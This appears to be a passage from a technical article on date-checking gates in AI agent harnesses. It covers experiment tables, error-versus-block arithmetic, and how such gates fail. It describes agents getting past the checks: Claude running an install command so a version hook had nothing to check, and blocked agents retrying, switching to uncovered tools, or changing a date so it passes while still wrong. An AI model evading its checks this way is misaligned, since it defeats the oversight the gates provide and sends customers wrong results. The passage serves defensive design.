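| Any of 18 files | Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.0% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Only one of 18 files | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
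| Only one of 18 files | Claude Opus 4.7 | 100.0% | 15.6% | 10.8% |
| One file, under time pressure | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With no limit on how many files they could read, both models opened the right one in only 2 of 20 trials. Most of Opus's remaining failures were malformed answers, which counted as breaking the rule in every scene.

The prompts reproduced in artluai's *AI agents hallucinate when they skip the rule that matters* probably exaggerate the problem. Under the prompt for the first condition, the model should consult the files "only where it seems necessary". Under the timed version, it should avoid tool calls unless it is blocked. An agent firmly instructed to open the file would probably do better.

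The experiment tested a required file rather than a date. It supports putting essential information in the context instead of leaving the model to fetch it, which is an argument for date injection. The receipt, the part that could hold back an answer, made no clear difference to accuracy.

#### A design for a date-gate test

CHAINS (2026), a project at the Swedish university KTH, ran a comparison that would also work well for date checks. The researchers gave Claude Code 20 small programming tasks with and without a hook that updates old version numbers of software packages, keeping everything else the same. In some cases, Claude ran an installation command instead of writing the version number to a file, so the hook had nothing to check.

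A test of a date gate could use the same pairs of runs, with a stale date line or an old summary in each task. It should count wrong dates that get past the gate, correct actions the gate blocks, and tasks the agent finishes correctly.

### Errors caught and correct actions blocked

Without such a test, a calculation can at least show which numbers matter. Let *N* be the number of dated actions and *p* the share with a wrong date. The gate sees a share *c* of all actions. Of those, it catches a share *s* of the wrong ones and mistakenly blocks a share *f* of the correct ones. Then:

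- errors caught = *N* × *p* × *c* × *s*
- errors missed = *N* × *p* − errors caught
- correct actions blocked = *N* × (1 − *p*) × *c* × *f*

Suppose 5% of 1,000 actions have a wrong date, and the gate checks all 1,000, catching 90% of the errors and blocking 2% of the correct actions. It catches 45 of the 50 errors and blocks 19 of the 950 correct actions. Each of the other rows in the table changes one of these invented numbers.

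| Case | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct actions blocked | Share of blocks that were right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting numbers | 45 | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| Only 1% of actions have a wrong date | 9 | 1 | 20 | 31% |
| The gate sees only 60% of actions | 27 | 23 | 11 | 70% |
| The gate blocks 10% of correct actions | 45 | 5 | 95 | 32% |

The second row shows that the same gate can become a nuisance as models improve. When errors are this rare, it blocks about two correct actions for each error it catches. The gate is still worthwhile if a wrong date does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a needless block. A missed court deadline easily meets that condition, but a wrong weekday in a private note may not.

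The third row shows the errors that get through when a hook checks file edits but not emails or shell commands. Extending the hook to cover both would prevent more errors than improving the date comparison.

Gates can differ greatly in accuracy. In the airline study, the cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all of them incorrect, while only 5% of the calls another gate blocked were incorrect. At that rate, a gate blocks 19 correct calls for every incorrect one.

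Developers can check whether a gate refuses valid calls before using it. Yu and colleagues ran their rules over records of earlier conversations during development and found one that would have refused 95.9% of the calls it covered in successful runs. A developer can test a date gate the same way on last month's successful bookings, but has to set the clock to the original time of each action. Otherwise, the gate will treat most of the booked dates as past.

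### How gates fail

A gate has to read the clock afresh for every check, because the time in an agent's prompt may be stale. tianpan.co's *Your Clock-in-Prompt Is a Correctness Boundary, Not a Log Field* describes an agent that booked a customer's call for Tuesday instead of Wednesday because its system prompt contained an hour-old time, from a copy cached just before midnight UTC. A gate that took its date from the same prompt would have approved the booking. The clock itself can also be wrong, so the gate can compare each reading with a second time source and with the last time in its own log. A reading earlier than the last logged time means that something is broken.

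Daylight saving time can also cause errors. The gate should store the time zone's name, such as America/Chicago, because a fixed offset from UTC doesn't show when the clocks change. Clocks in Chicago went back an hour on 1 November 2026. A gate that calculated "tomorrow at 3 p.m." on 31 October by adding 24 hours to 3 p.m. that day would have produced 2 p.m. on 1 November.

The harness should store the date a job is for separately from the time it runs, and the model shouldn't be able to change either. If a report for 30 November fails and the harness runs it again on 2 December, "today" in the instructions still means 30 November. A gate that checks only against the current time would block the correct date or change it. Similarly, if a booking for "tomorrow" fails just before midnight and the harness retries it after midnight, the retry should use the date from the log instead of resolving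 "tomorrow" again.

An agent may need to enter a birthday, correct last month's invoice or describe an old meeting, so a rule against all past dates would block valid work. The rule has to depend on the field. For example, it should require a future date for a new appointment but reject one for a date of birth. In free text, the gate often can't classify the date it finds. Reis's instructions therefore call only for a warning when "tomorrow" appears beside a date that has passed, and have the agent ask whether the document is old.

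The developer must also decide what happens when the clock or the gate stops working. Reddy and colleagues let the action proceed if a gate crashed, which avoids needless blocks but leaves the action unchecked. Claude Code's hooks normally do the same after a crash or a timeout, though developers can now set them to block instead. Blocking makes sense for payments, bookings and messages to customers, which are hard to undo. For a draft that someone will read first, a warning is usually enough.

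A gate that blocks tools by default can also block the ones needed to pass it. In Yu and colleagues' work, a model turned the rule "authenticate the user before any action" into a gate that blocked the two tools needed for authentication. A date gate that blocks tools until the agent has read the clock therefore has to exempt the clock tool.

Finally, the agent may respond badly to a block. An agent that doesn't accept the date can't override the comparison, but it can repeat the same call until the harness stops it, or use a tool that the gate doesn't cover. It can also pass the gate by making a different mistake. If the gate blocks "Friday 19 November", changing it to "Friday 20 November" makes the weekday match but sends the customer the wrong date. The error message should therefore give the booked date, and the gate has to check the new version too.

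A correct block doesn't ensure that the agent completes the task. On the airline tasks where at least one gate activated, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, so about two-thirds of those attempts still failed. After a second or third block on the same action, the harness should pass the decision to a person, along with the clock reading and the user's original words.
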